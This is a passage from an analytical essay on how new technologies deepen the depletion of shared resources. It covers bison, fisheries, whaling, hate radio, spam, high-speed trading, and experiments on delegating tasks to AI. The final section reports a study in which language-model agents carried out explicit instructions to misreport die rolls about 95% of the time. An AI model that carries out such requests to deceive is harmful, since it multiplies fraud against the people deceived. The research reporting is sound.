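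Taylor cites an estimate that all hunters, including Native hunters, killed fewer than 500,000 bison a year before 1870. A herd at its most productive could have replaced about 750,000 a year. But Taylor concedes that Canada was different. Native and Métis hunters there began supplying robes and dried meat to traders in the 1820s, and they had destroyed the smaller Canadian herd by 1879 without a market for summer hides. People could therefore exhaust a herd without the new tanning method, but it took them about half a century.

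*Neither stable nor pristine* (Shaw, 2021) gives more weight to the decades before 1870 in explaining the bison's decline. Robe traders wanted the lighter skins of females, so the herds produced fewer calves. Bison had also been safe in the empty land between warring nations, but hunters entered it after a peace agreement in 1840. A ten-year drought began in 1846. One branch of the American Fur Company shipped 89,000 robes in 1853 but 50,000 in 1859, despite strong demand. *Bison and People on the North American Plains* (Oosterom, 2017) reviews a book by historians who also reject deliberate mass killing as the only cause.

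Taylor had considered earlier versions of this account and replied that larger herds in 1870 would just have made the hide hunt last longer. The export figures support that reply, since hunters couldn't have shipped 6 million hides from herds that were nearly gone. But Taylor's reply also implies that the herds disappeared so quickly partly because of earlier losses. The two accounts fit together fairly well if earlier pressures reduced the herds and the hide trade then finished them off in about a decade.

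Other objections concern who deserves the blame. HistoryNet, a popular history site, describes New York tanners buying a hunter's 57 spare hides and finding that they made excellent machine belts, which would make the invention partly American. Taylor went through the hunter's surviving ledgers and found sales to a dealer but none to tanners. Cafe Hayek's *Buffaloed* (2011), a post on an economics blog, accepts that the tanning method led to more killing but treats Taylor's history as an example of capitalist institutions working. Private ownership did help at the end, when a few ranchers caught and bred bison and probably saved the species, but by then millions of bison that nobody owned were dead.

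### Norwegian herring and the power block

Crews in the Norwegian winter herring fishery surrounded shoals with a purse seine, a long net that closes at the bottom, and for years they hauled it in by hand. In the 1960s, the power block, a powered pulley that hangs above the deck, spread through the fleet and let smaller crews haul much bigger nets. By the 1970s, fishing had nearly wiped out the herring.

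Gordon and Hannesson, in *The Norwegian Winter Herring Fishery*, estimated how technological changes had affected the stock and concluded that the power block was the main cause of its collapse. (This is Daniel Gordon, not the H. Scott Gordon of the open-access model.)

Herring are especially vulnerable to such a tool because they swim in shoals. When a herring stock halves, the remaining fish still gather in dense shoals, and a crew that finds one can fill its net as before. Catches therefore stay high until very few shoals are left, whereas in the open-access model a boat's catch halves when the stock halves. Bison on the summer plains were easy to kill because they also gathered in dense groups.

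Gordon and Hannesson tested how closely catches followed the size of the stock and unexpectedly found a clear link for the 1950s. Their simulation suggested that better technology could have produced this link by letting boats travel further. If so, a statistical link between catch and stock can partly reflect where boats could go.

In the same years, boats also acquired sonar, several countries enlarged their fleets, the northern seas cooled, and crews caught large numbers of young herring that had never spawned. These causes are hard to separate in the history of a single stock. The power block is a convincing main cause of the collapse's speed, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have caused a collapse if catch limits had been in place.

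### British trawling, 1889 to 2007

The British record covers a much longer period. Trawlers drag nets along the seabed for fish such as cod, haddock and plaice. In 1885 a government inquiry investigated complaints that trawling was depleting the fish, but it reached no firm conclusion because nobody had kept statistics. Officials then began to collect them. *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing on UK bottom trawl fisheries* (Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts, 2010) uses the figures for England and Wales from 1889 onwards.

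The researchers measured the fleet in "smack units" to account for improvements in boats. One unit is the catching power of a single sailing trawler, or smack, of the 1880s. For each year, they multiplied the number of large trawlers by published estimates of a typical trawler's catching power at the time, then divided that year's landings by the result. Landings per unit of catching power fell by 94% between 1889 and 2007, and by more for some species.

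| Species | Tonnes per unit, first five years | Tonnes per unit, last five years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | 4.27 | 0.58 | 86.6% |
| Hake | 1.63 | 0.07 | 95.2% |
| Plaice | 8.18 | 0.23 | 97.2% |
| Haddock | 20.72 | 0.19 | 99.1% |
| Halibut | 1.03 | under 0.01 | 99.8% |

For decades, new technology and new fishing grounds hid the decline in fish stocks. Landings rose in the 1890s as steam replaced sail, but the biologist Walter Garstang showed in 1900 that landings per unit of fishing power had fallen by about 39% in ten years. Between the world wars, boats began to fish in the Arctic and off West Africa, and landings per unit of power rose. Landings per unit began to drop steeply in 1957, but total landings held up for another decade because the fleet kept getting more powerful. The fleet's power peaked in 1972, well after total landings had started to fall.

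The index is a disputable measure of fish numbers. Thurstan and colleagues acknowledge that landings also depend on the law and on how many fish crews throw back. European catch limits have restricted landings since 1983, but most of the decline came earlier. Adding 50% to all landings since 1983 to account for discarded fish would still leave an overall fall in the index of more than 91%. After 1983 the index seems to understate the problem, since it fell by only 5% by 2007 while direct estimates for seven major species fell by 42.6%. Thurstan and colleagues blame politicians, who routinely set quotas 25–35% above the level that scientists considered safe.

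A stronger objection is that British boats lost access to some of their best waters. From the late 1960s to the late 1970s, Iceland and other countries claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 50 and then 200 nautical miles from their coasts. Thurstan and colleagues reply that these claims were a response to shrinking stocks, and that the steep decline began earlier. Shrinking stocks explain how the decline started, but the closures would have reduced British landings even if fish had been plentiful.

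The index also depends on the estimates of fishing power, which come from trawlers that fished for cod in the North Sea. Official figures for landings per 100 hours of trawling show a similar trend, but Thurstan and colleagues adjusted those for fishing power too, so they are not a fully independent check. But even a large error would not change the conclusion much. If a trawler of 2007 were only half as powerful as they assumed, the fall would be 88% instead of 94%. Unadjusted landings also fell. In 1889, a fleet that relied mostly on sail landed twice as many bottom-living fish in the United Kingdom as the fleet of 2007 did.

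### Sea urchins and the buyers who moved on

New markets, like new machines, can reach a coast suddenly. After Japan's sea urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, importers turned to other countries for the roe. Harvests rose and fell in one region after another, including Korea, the Pacific coast of North America, Chile and Russia, before the demand reached the north-west Atlantic. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) warns that such exploitation can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. The economist Mancur Olson's term "roving bandit" describes someone who robs one place and moves to the next, and so has no reason to leave anything for later.

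Johnson, Wilson and colleagues describe Maine's sea urchin fishery in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*. Earlier overfishing had removed most of the cod and other predators, and urchins covered large areas of the shallow seabed. Buyers arrived in 1987. Fishers landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins that year and about 42 million in 1993, and by 1994 nearly 3,000 divers and boat crews had licences. At first, harvesting improved the catch, because the crowded urchins had been starving and those that remained had more to eat and produced better roe.

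The state responded, but slowly compared with the boom. It required permits from 1992, set a minimum size and a closed season in 1993, and stopped issuing new licences in 1994. In 1996 it created a council of industry members and scientists to advise on the rules, a form of shared management. By then landings had fallen to 25.8 million pounds, and in 2009 they were 1.45 million.

Johnson and colleagues think the main problem was scale. Divers prefer urchins that feed on seaweed near the top of an underwater ledge. When a diver removes them, hungrier ones climb up from deeper water and are worth harvesting a month or two later. A diver who owned the ledge would gain by waiting. But the rules divided the coast into two zones, each more than 100 miles long, and any licensed diver could work any ledge within a zone. If one diver left urchins behind, another could take them the next day. One fisher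 compared sharing information about a good spot to "handing the guy my wallet".

An overharvested ledge also might not recover, even if every diver stayed away. Once its urchins were gone, seaweed grew back and sheltered crabs, which ate the young urchins that settled there.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on interviews with seven people: four fishers, a buyer and two government scientists. The history also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the council started three years after the peak and Maine never limited the total catch. Nova Scotia tried giving fishers exclusive areas and had mixed results at best, partly because of disease. So smaller areas might have helped in Maine, but nobody knows whether they would have been enough.

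### Stocks that lasted or came back

Lobster fishers work the same coast under the same state agency, but their fishery did far better. They landed about 20 million pounds a year for much of the twentieth century and more than 130 million in 2016. Crews from each harbour defend their own grounds, sometimes by cutting outsiders' traps. They notch the tails of egg-bearing females, and nobody may land a notched lobster. Other rules protect small and very large lobsters, and licence holders elect local councils. Johnson and colleagues note that management works at several scales, which tend to match the lobster's biology and the groups that fishers form.

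The loss of cod, which eat young lobsters, probably also helped the lobsters, as it had helped urchins. Warmer water favoured them for a time, but landings have fallen by a third or more since 2016 as the sea has continued to warm. Maine's lobster fishery therefore shows that a heavily fished commons can last for generations, but not that its rules caused the boom.

Norwegian herring recovered after Norway banned nearly all fishing for them in the early 1970s. By then the spawning stock had fallen to less than 100,000 tonnes, from several million in the 1950s. Recovery was slow until 1983, when an unusually large number of young herring survived, and the stock was back to several million tonnes by the late 1990s. Boats still had power blocks and sonar during the recovery. The few remaining herring stayed close to the Norwegian coast, so a single government could protect them.

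That advantage disappeared as the stock grew and herring again migrated through the waters of several countries and the open ocean between them. For much of the time since 2013, those countries have failed to agree on how to divide the catch, and their separate quotas have added up to more than scientists advised. The governments could measure the stock and knew the safe limit, but each still wanted a larger share.

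Whales were harder to protect because they cross whole oceans. Members of the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1985–86 season. Some populations have since grown substantially. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil fell to a few hundred in the 1950s and now number about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. The moratorium was not the only cause, because the Commission had already banned the hunting of humpbacks and blue whales in the 1960s.

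The earlier bans show how much monitoring matters. In the decades after the Second World War, the Soviet Union reported killing fewer than 3,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but its fleets killed more than 48,000. Large-scale cheating ended only after international observers began sailing with the fleets in 1972. By the time of the moratorium, other oils had also replaced whale oil, and few countries still had a whaling industry to defend. Even so, protection has not saved every population. Hunting North Atlantic right whales has been illegal since the 1930s, but fewer than 400 survive because ships hit them and fishing ropes entangle them.

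### What collapses can and cannot prove

A new tool or market did the most damage where four other conditions held. Buyers kept paying well as the catch grew, as they did for bison hides. The animals stayed easy to find even when scarce, as herring did, or buyers could move to another coast, as they did for urchins. People who held back could not stop others from taking what they left. No one enforced a limit until the stock had run down. Where at least one of these conditions failed, the stock was more likely to survive. Demand for whale oil disappeared, lobster crews could keep outsiders away, and one government controlled the last of the herring.

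These histories cannot show how often new technology ruins a commons, because historians and economists chose most of them for their dramatic endings. If 100 fisheries adopted a better net and ten collapsed, a book about those ten would mention the new net in every chapter but leave out the 90 fisheries that survived. Alaskan salmon crews also use power blocks, but the state limits the number of boats and closes fishing grounds when too few salmon reach the rivers to spawn. Salmon catches there rose to record levels decades after crews began using power blocks.

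A fair estimate of a new tool's effect on shared stocks would have to follow every fishery that adopted it, whatever the outcome. Without such an estimate, the best evidence comes from comparing similar places or stocks, but even close neighbours can differ in something important. Maine's lobster and urchin fisheries, for example, share a coast and a regulator, but they differ in how visible the fishing is. Lobster crews mark their traps with floating buoys in their own colours, so everyone in the harbour can see who is fishing where, while urchin divers leave no such markers.

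## Radio, junk email and high-speed trading: measured effects of earlier technology

Two villages on either side of a hill may differ in little except what their radios can pick up. Economists have used such accidents of geography or timing to measure the effects of a technology. A study that uses an accident like this in place of random assignment is called a natural experiment.

Researchers have good measurements of the effects of radio, which increased scale; junk email, which cut the cost of each act; and high-speed trading, which increased speed.

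### Hills and hate radio in Rwanda

From April to July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized power in Rwanda organised the murder of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station with close ties to the extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Its founders wanted the killing, unlike Hardin's herder, who merely ignores the harm. But the case lets us measure unusually well how much harm extra reach can add to a campaign whose organisers already have a motive.

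FM radio signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill can block reception in one village but not in the next. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used maps and engineering software to predict whether an ordinary receiver could pick up RTLM in each 90-metre square of land, and then calculated the share of each village with reception.

Simply comparing places with and without reception would be misleading, because the founders chose where to put their two transmitters. One stood on a high mountain in the north-west, near the extremists' political base, and the other in Kigali, the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mainly on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

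Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for crimes in the genocide. The courts charged about 77,000 people with organised violence, mostly as members of militias, and about 433,000 with violence as individuals. A village with full radio reception had 62–69% more people prosecuted than a similar village with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, roughly 10% of the total, to the station.

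The station accounts for about 6.5% of the individual violence but 29% of the militia violence, or 22,000 participants. Reception in their own villages explains only about 6,000 of those participants, and reception nearby explains the other 16,000. Militia violence in a village rose when more people within 10 kilometres could hear the station, even if the village itself could not. In interviews by other researchers, killers described militiamen arriving in vehicles from the surrounding area to lead bigger attacks. Radio reached some of the organisers, who then recruited in person.

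Two checks support the result. Reception of the much less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no detectable effect on violence, so access to a radio signal alone was not enough. In a later household survey, surviving mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, which fits the killers' targeting of men and boys more than women and girls. There are no reliable counts of deaths by village, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths relies on the speculative assumption that deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions.

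### Signals, listeners and killers

The software predicted where people could hear RTLM, but nobody recorded who listened. Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that this gap undermines the estimate. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, yet by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses. One militiaman used to listen to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings and then tell his neighbours what he had heard.

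If people in villages without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, the difference between villages would shrink, and the study would usually underestimate radio's effect. That part of the objection casts doubt on the precise figure of 51,000 more than on the existence of an effect. Danning's more troublesome point is that terrain, which influenced the software's predictions, may also have influenced whether families lived on hillsides or in valleys, where reception is worse. The prediction errors might then follow a pattern that biases the result in either direction.

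Danning also tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence in villages not used to fit the statistical model. Given two villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without them. This is a reason to distrust exact figures, but it is weak evidence that radio had no effect, because a cause of one-tenth of the violence can easily go undetected among larger ones. Danning wrote the article while working for a US group that campaigns for free speech.

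*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, by the political scientist Scott Straus, reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide from 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. The timing also suggests that radio did not play a dominant role, because most of the killing was over by early May and the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts came later. But few recordings survive from the worst weeks, and the prisoners may not have told the truth.

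Straus doubts that anyone knows the station's range. At the trial of the station's founders, a radio technician testified that its mountain transmitter was weaker than its other one, in Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used official data that list the mountain transmitter as ten times as powerful as the Kigali one. If the technician was right, the reception map based on those data is inaccurate.

Straus concludes that radio had "marginal and conditional" effects, and he restated the case in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's article. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 90% of the violence to other causes, and 15% of Straus's respondents said that radio led them to take part. Those respondents were more likely than the others to have led attacks. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence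 in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, adds that an average effect cannot show whether the broadcasts would have mattered without the violence around them. The extremists already had an army, local officials and militias. Radio enlarged that organisation, but the evidence gives no reason to think that broadcasts could have replaced it.

### German radio under two governments

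RTLM had one owner and one message, but in Germany the message changed while the transmitters stayed in place, which allows a different test. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) distinguish three periods. German radio avoided politics until 1929. From 1929 the elected Weimar governments used it for their own political messages and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. In the five-week campaign that followed, Nazi officials appeared on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

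Adena and colleagues compared changes in the Nazi vote across more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. They then estimated what the party's vote would have been without radio.

| Election | Who controlled political radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

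Radio lowered the Nazis' vote share by about four percentage points while their opponents controlled broadcasting, and raised it by about three within weeks of the Nazis taking over. The Nazis also controlled the police and had arrested the Communist leaders before polling day, so radio alone did not decide the 1933 election.

Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so the researchers also used distance from transmitters. Because transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, the researchers adjusted for population, occupations, distance from large cities and votes cast in 1924, before most people could get radio. Signal strength had no link with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio carried no politics. The reversal in radio's effect between 1930 and 1933 is even stronger evidence, because a hidden difference between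 well-connected and poorly connected districts could explain it only by hurting the Nazis in 1930 and helping them in 1933.

Adena and colleagues also estimate that Weimar radio persuaded about 37% of its audience not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, and that Nazi radio persuaded about 10% to vote Nazi in 1933. Both percentages are rough because they assume four listeners of voting age for each radio licence. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to dissuade people from voting for a party than to persuade them to vote for one.

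After 1933, the effects of antisemitic radio propaganda differed widely between towns. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength raised deportations of Jews before 1942 by 21% and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper by 22%. Many of those deportations began when a neighbour denounced someone. To measure older prejudice, the researchers looked at cities that already had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century and checked whether residents had attacked it during the Black Death. In cities with such attacks, radio's effect was roughly three times the average. In cities without them, the same increase in signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

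Votes for an antisemitic party in 1924, a more recent guide to opinion in 1937 than violence in 1349, gave a similar pattern, with radio having larger effects where the party had done well. The voting data did not show the reversal, so that finding depends on a smaller group of old cities. Radio had no clear average effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because the Nazi party organised those attacks itself and needed little help from residents whom radio had persuaded.

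A broadcaster has to send the same message to every listener, including those it will repel. A language model can write a different message for each person, and experiments on AI persuasion can measure how much this tailoring adds to a message's effect.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Radio stations are expensive and few, but anyone can send email cheaply, so email resembles an open-access fishery in which the catch is other people's attention. Postal advertisers have to be selective because printing and delivering a million letters costs at least $250,000. At the average response rate of 2.15% cited in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), each response costs about $12. The paper puts the retail price of sending a million junk emails, or spam, at under $80.

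Researchers had no reliable figure for how often spam led to a sale, because spammers do not publish accounts. Kanich and colleagues measured this by secretly joining Storm, a network of hijacked home computers. They ran eight of the intermediate machines that relayed orders from Storm's controllers, and replaced the links in some of the emails with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copies took no card details, so the researchers counted a visitor who tried to buy as a sale. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, and recipients who clicked were safer than they would have been on the real sites.

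The study covered 469 million emails in three campaigns. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy and sent almost 350 million emails over 26 days. It produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million emails, according to KDnuggets' *Study shows how spammers cash in* (2008). The Computer Crime Research Center reports an average order of about $100 and puts the whole Storm network's pharmacy income at about $3.5 million a year. An IBM security specialist had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

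Spam depends on cheap sending. At that response rate, each sale by post would have cost more than $3 million. Even at the retail price of $80 per million emails, a sale worth $100 would have cost $1,000. The campaign could be profitable only if its organisers sent mail for far less than that, which they could do because the owners of the hijacked computers paid for the machines, electricity and connection. In the earlier model's terms, *c* had fallen so far that it was worth sending hundreds of millions of emails even though almost none led to a sale.

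AI cannot reduce that cost much further. It is more likely to raise the response rate by tailoring each message to its reader and answering replies, which used to take a person's time. If one reader in a million bought instead of one in 12.5 million, the same campaign would make 350 sales.

### The bill for everyone else

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. Other people therefore lose about $100 for every dollar of revenue. In the example of the ten herders, the damage was only three times the gain. A working paper with the same title (Reiley and Rao, 2012) calculates that spam's ratio of damage to gain is at least 100 times that of pollution from cars and three times that of car theft.

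*The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) breaks down the $20 billion cost. People waste time deleting junk and sometimes miss real messages that land in the junk folder. Companies buy filtering services and need more than five times the server capacity they would need without spam. Most of the total, $14–18 billion, falls on users, and much of that depends on what an hour of their time is worth. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, puts the spammers' benefit nearer $300 million, which would lower the ratio of cost to benefit to about 67. But the comparison sets American costs against worldwide revenue, so a worldwide ratio would be higher.

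Yet people still use email. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports about 100 billion spam messages a day, most of which providers block before they reach even the junk folder. Early filters blocked mail from addresses known for spam, so spammers sent it through hijacked computers with no record of spamming. When other filters learned which words and links were typical of junk, spammers made their software vary every message. Kanich and colleagues note that filtering also led spammers to send more, since fewer messages got through.

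Large email providers had an advantage against spam. A company that handles mail for hundreds of millions of people can recognise a spam campaign from its first few thousand copies and block the rest. Reiley and Rao think this advantage helped to concentrate email among a few companies. Filtering kept email usable, but it also made large providers the gatekeepers of a system that anyone could once join on equal terms.

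Blocking payments targeted spammers' income instead of their messages. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. A few banks processed the card payments for 95% of the drugs, software and fake luxury goods in their data. A spammer can replace a blocked website in minutes, but finding a new bank takes much longer. When owners of the copied brands complained to the card networks, banks closed accounts, and some large sellers could no longer take cards reliably.

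Rao and Reiley expected such pressure to work because margins were thin. They argue, in a passage quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, that higher costs for merchants could make many campaigns unprofitable at the going price of $20–50 per million emails. Gizmodo's *All the Spam in the World Makes $200 Million* reports that they thought costlier payment processing would probably do more than government intervention. The method works only against people who need to collect money from strangers. It would not have stopped the millions of fake comments that the US communications regulator received in 2017, because their senders were not selling anything.

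### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Spam made it cheap to act many times. In financial markets, traders paid heavily to act slightly sooner.

Firms called market makers post prices at which they will buy and sell shares, and earn the difference. If one offers to sell a share at £10.00 and a price change elsewhere makes the share worth £10.02, anyone who accepts the offer before the market maker cancels it gains 2 pence a share. The market maker hurries to cancel while other firms hurry to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead.

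A market maker that keeps losing these races widens the gap between its buying and selling prices to recover the losses. Everyone who trades then pays a little more, including pension funds that never race. The racers damage a resource that all investors depend on, the ability to trade cheaply.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured how often traders race each other to trade. It used records of every message sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the attempts that came too late, which ordinary market records omit. There was about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies, and the most common length of a race was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

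A typical race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. Spread over all trading, the races acted like a tax of about 0.005%, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the counts because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

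Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for shares of large companies in New York. Computers made trading cheaper overall, although the races offset part of the saving.

Unlike overfishing, which eventually makes fishing less rewarding, faster trading did not reduce the reward for being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices briefly diverged, a trader could profit by buying one and selling the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. The profit from each opportunity hardly changed, and each firm had to keep spending on speed to avoid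 losing its share.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or 9%, below the previous day's close. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two US market regulators, traced the start of the collapse to an investment company that wanted to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index.

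The company's program sold at a pace set to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

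The high-speed firms do not seem to have started the fall. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) found that they traded in much the same way during the crash as in the three days before it. Their ordinary behaviour became harmful when a large seller entered a nervous market. US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, who had placed large orders he did not intend to complete. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to faking orders, but how much those orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

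The fall in futures ended when the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. The exchange had programmed the computers in advance to pause whenever the next trades would move the price too far. Individual shares had no common rule of this kind, and many kept falling. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

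### Taking away the reward for speed

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. During a halt, a trader who can react in a millionth of a second has no advantage over one who needs a minute, and people have time to check whether the price makes sense. Five weeks after the crash, US regulators approved five-minute halts for the shares of large companies. From 2013, a broader rule prevented trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes.

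Circuit breakers can also cause the rush they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once prices neared a limit, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance. Closing for the rest of the day gave them a reason to panic that a five-second halt did not. The rule closed the market twice in four days before the authorities suspended it.

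Circuit breakers don't prevent the small races that occur every minute of a normal day. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending these races with batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Orders that arrived in the same interval would count as simultaneous.

In the example of the share that rises to £10.02, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the old offer before the auction. If it didn't, several firms would bid against one another for the share until the price approached £10.02, so the gain would go to the seller instead of the fastest buyer. With a tenth of a second between auctions, a lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news broke in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction.

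Few exchanges have replaced continuous trading with such auctions. Taiwan used them for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020, mainly to match other large markets. Exchanges are best placed to end the races, but they profit from them by selling fast connections and data to the firms that race.

### Who could close the channel

All three technologies had a bottleneck where someone could limit the harm: the radio transmitter, the mail provider or bank, and the exchange. Whether they did so depended on their own interests. The Weimar government kept the Nazis off the radio, and the Nazis later used the same equipment to exclude everyone else. Email providers had to fight spam or lose customers.

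AI companies control a similar chokepoint when they run a model on their own servers, because they can refuse requests and close accounts. They lose that control if anyone can download the model. Defenders then have to rely on later chokepoints, such as the inbox or the bank.

Audiences' resistance limited some harms more than others. A political party needs millions of votes, so listeners who reject its message are an obstacle. A spammer can ignore 12.5 million people who do not respond if one does, and RTLM needed to reach only enough local leaders to raise militias. Evidence that most people resist a message is therefore reassuring about elections but much less so about fraud or violence.

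The defences mostly arrived late. When the US Congress passed its first national law against spam in 2003, junk already made up about half of all email. In Rwanda, UN peacekeeping commander Roméo Dallaire urged other countries to jam the radio station RTLM during the killing. Yanagizawa-Drott recounts that the US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and that others objected on grounds of free speech and Rwandan sovereignty. The State Department decided against jamming, and RTLM kept broadcasting until rebel forces took power in July.

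## Controlled experiments on people and AI agents

In the studies of Rwandan and German radio, terrain and distance determined who could hear the broadcasts, whereas in an experiment researchers choose at random who gets the technology. If the groups with and without it are large, a clear difference between them afterwards almost certainly comes from the technology. But the setting is artificial, the participants know they are in a study, and they can win or lose very little.

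Researchers have used experiments to test whether people cheat more when an AI acts for them, how well AI changes people's minds, and what AI agents do to a resource they share.

### Cheating through a machine

Most people dislike thinking of themselves as cheats, which discourages them from cheating. If delegating the act to a machine weakens this deterrent, people will cheat more even though they are no greedier. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a die-roll task that behavioural scientists have used in hundreds of studies.

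Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number and earned one US cent for each spot reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. The researchers assigned each person who used the program to one of three ways of instructing it:

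- **Rules:** the participant chose which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** the participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one exaggerated some rolls, and one reported only sixes.
- **Goals:** the participant set a dial with seven positions, from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
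|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Program, with rules | about 75% |
| Program, with examples | about 50% |
| Program, with a goal | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 205 people had to report the rolls themselves and another 596 could choose whether to use the program. About half of those with a choice used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it. Their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

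Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. A person who turns a dial towards profit does not have to spell out the lie, as they would if they told the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote rules, because a rule states the lie as plainly as a false report does. The fall in honesty from 95% to 75% suggests that people find it easier to cheat when something else carries out the act, even if they have to describe it exactly.

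The dial result is less certain than it looks. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have seemed honest 14% of the time, close to the actual 15%. The pattern held when the researchers compared reported totals and when they relabeled the dial, but careless choices would inflate the totals too. The result for rules is easier to trust because those participants had to pick each false number.

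The prize for cheating was at most 25 cents, though a larger prize might not have led to much more cheating. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of similar tasks and found that larger prizes hardly changed how much people lied. But even the largest prizes in those studies were far below what a company can gain from fraud.

### Helpers who refuse

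People usually instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, as they would an employee. In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human helper and for an AI agent, each of whom would report die rolls for them. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more often than they asked the human.

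Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as helpers and paid them to follow the instructions. They compared these people with AI agents that ran on the language model GPT-4 and, in later tests, on three other models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the human helpers obeyed about 40% of the time and the AI agents about 95%. The gap remained when each kind of helper received instructions written for the other, so differences in wording do not explain it.

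If 100 people ask for full cheating, human helpers will carry out about 40 of the requests and AI agents about 95. AI agents therefore more than double the harm compared with human helpers, even though the same number of people want to cheat.

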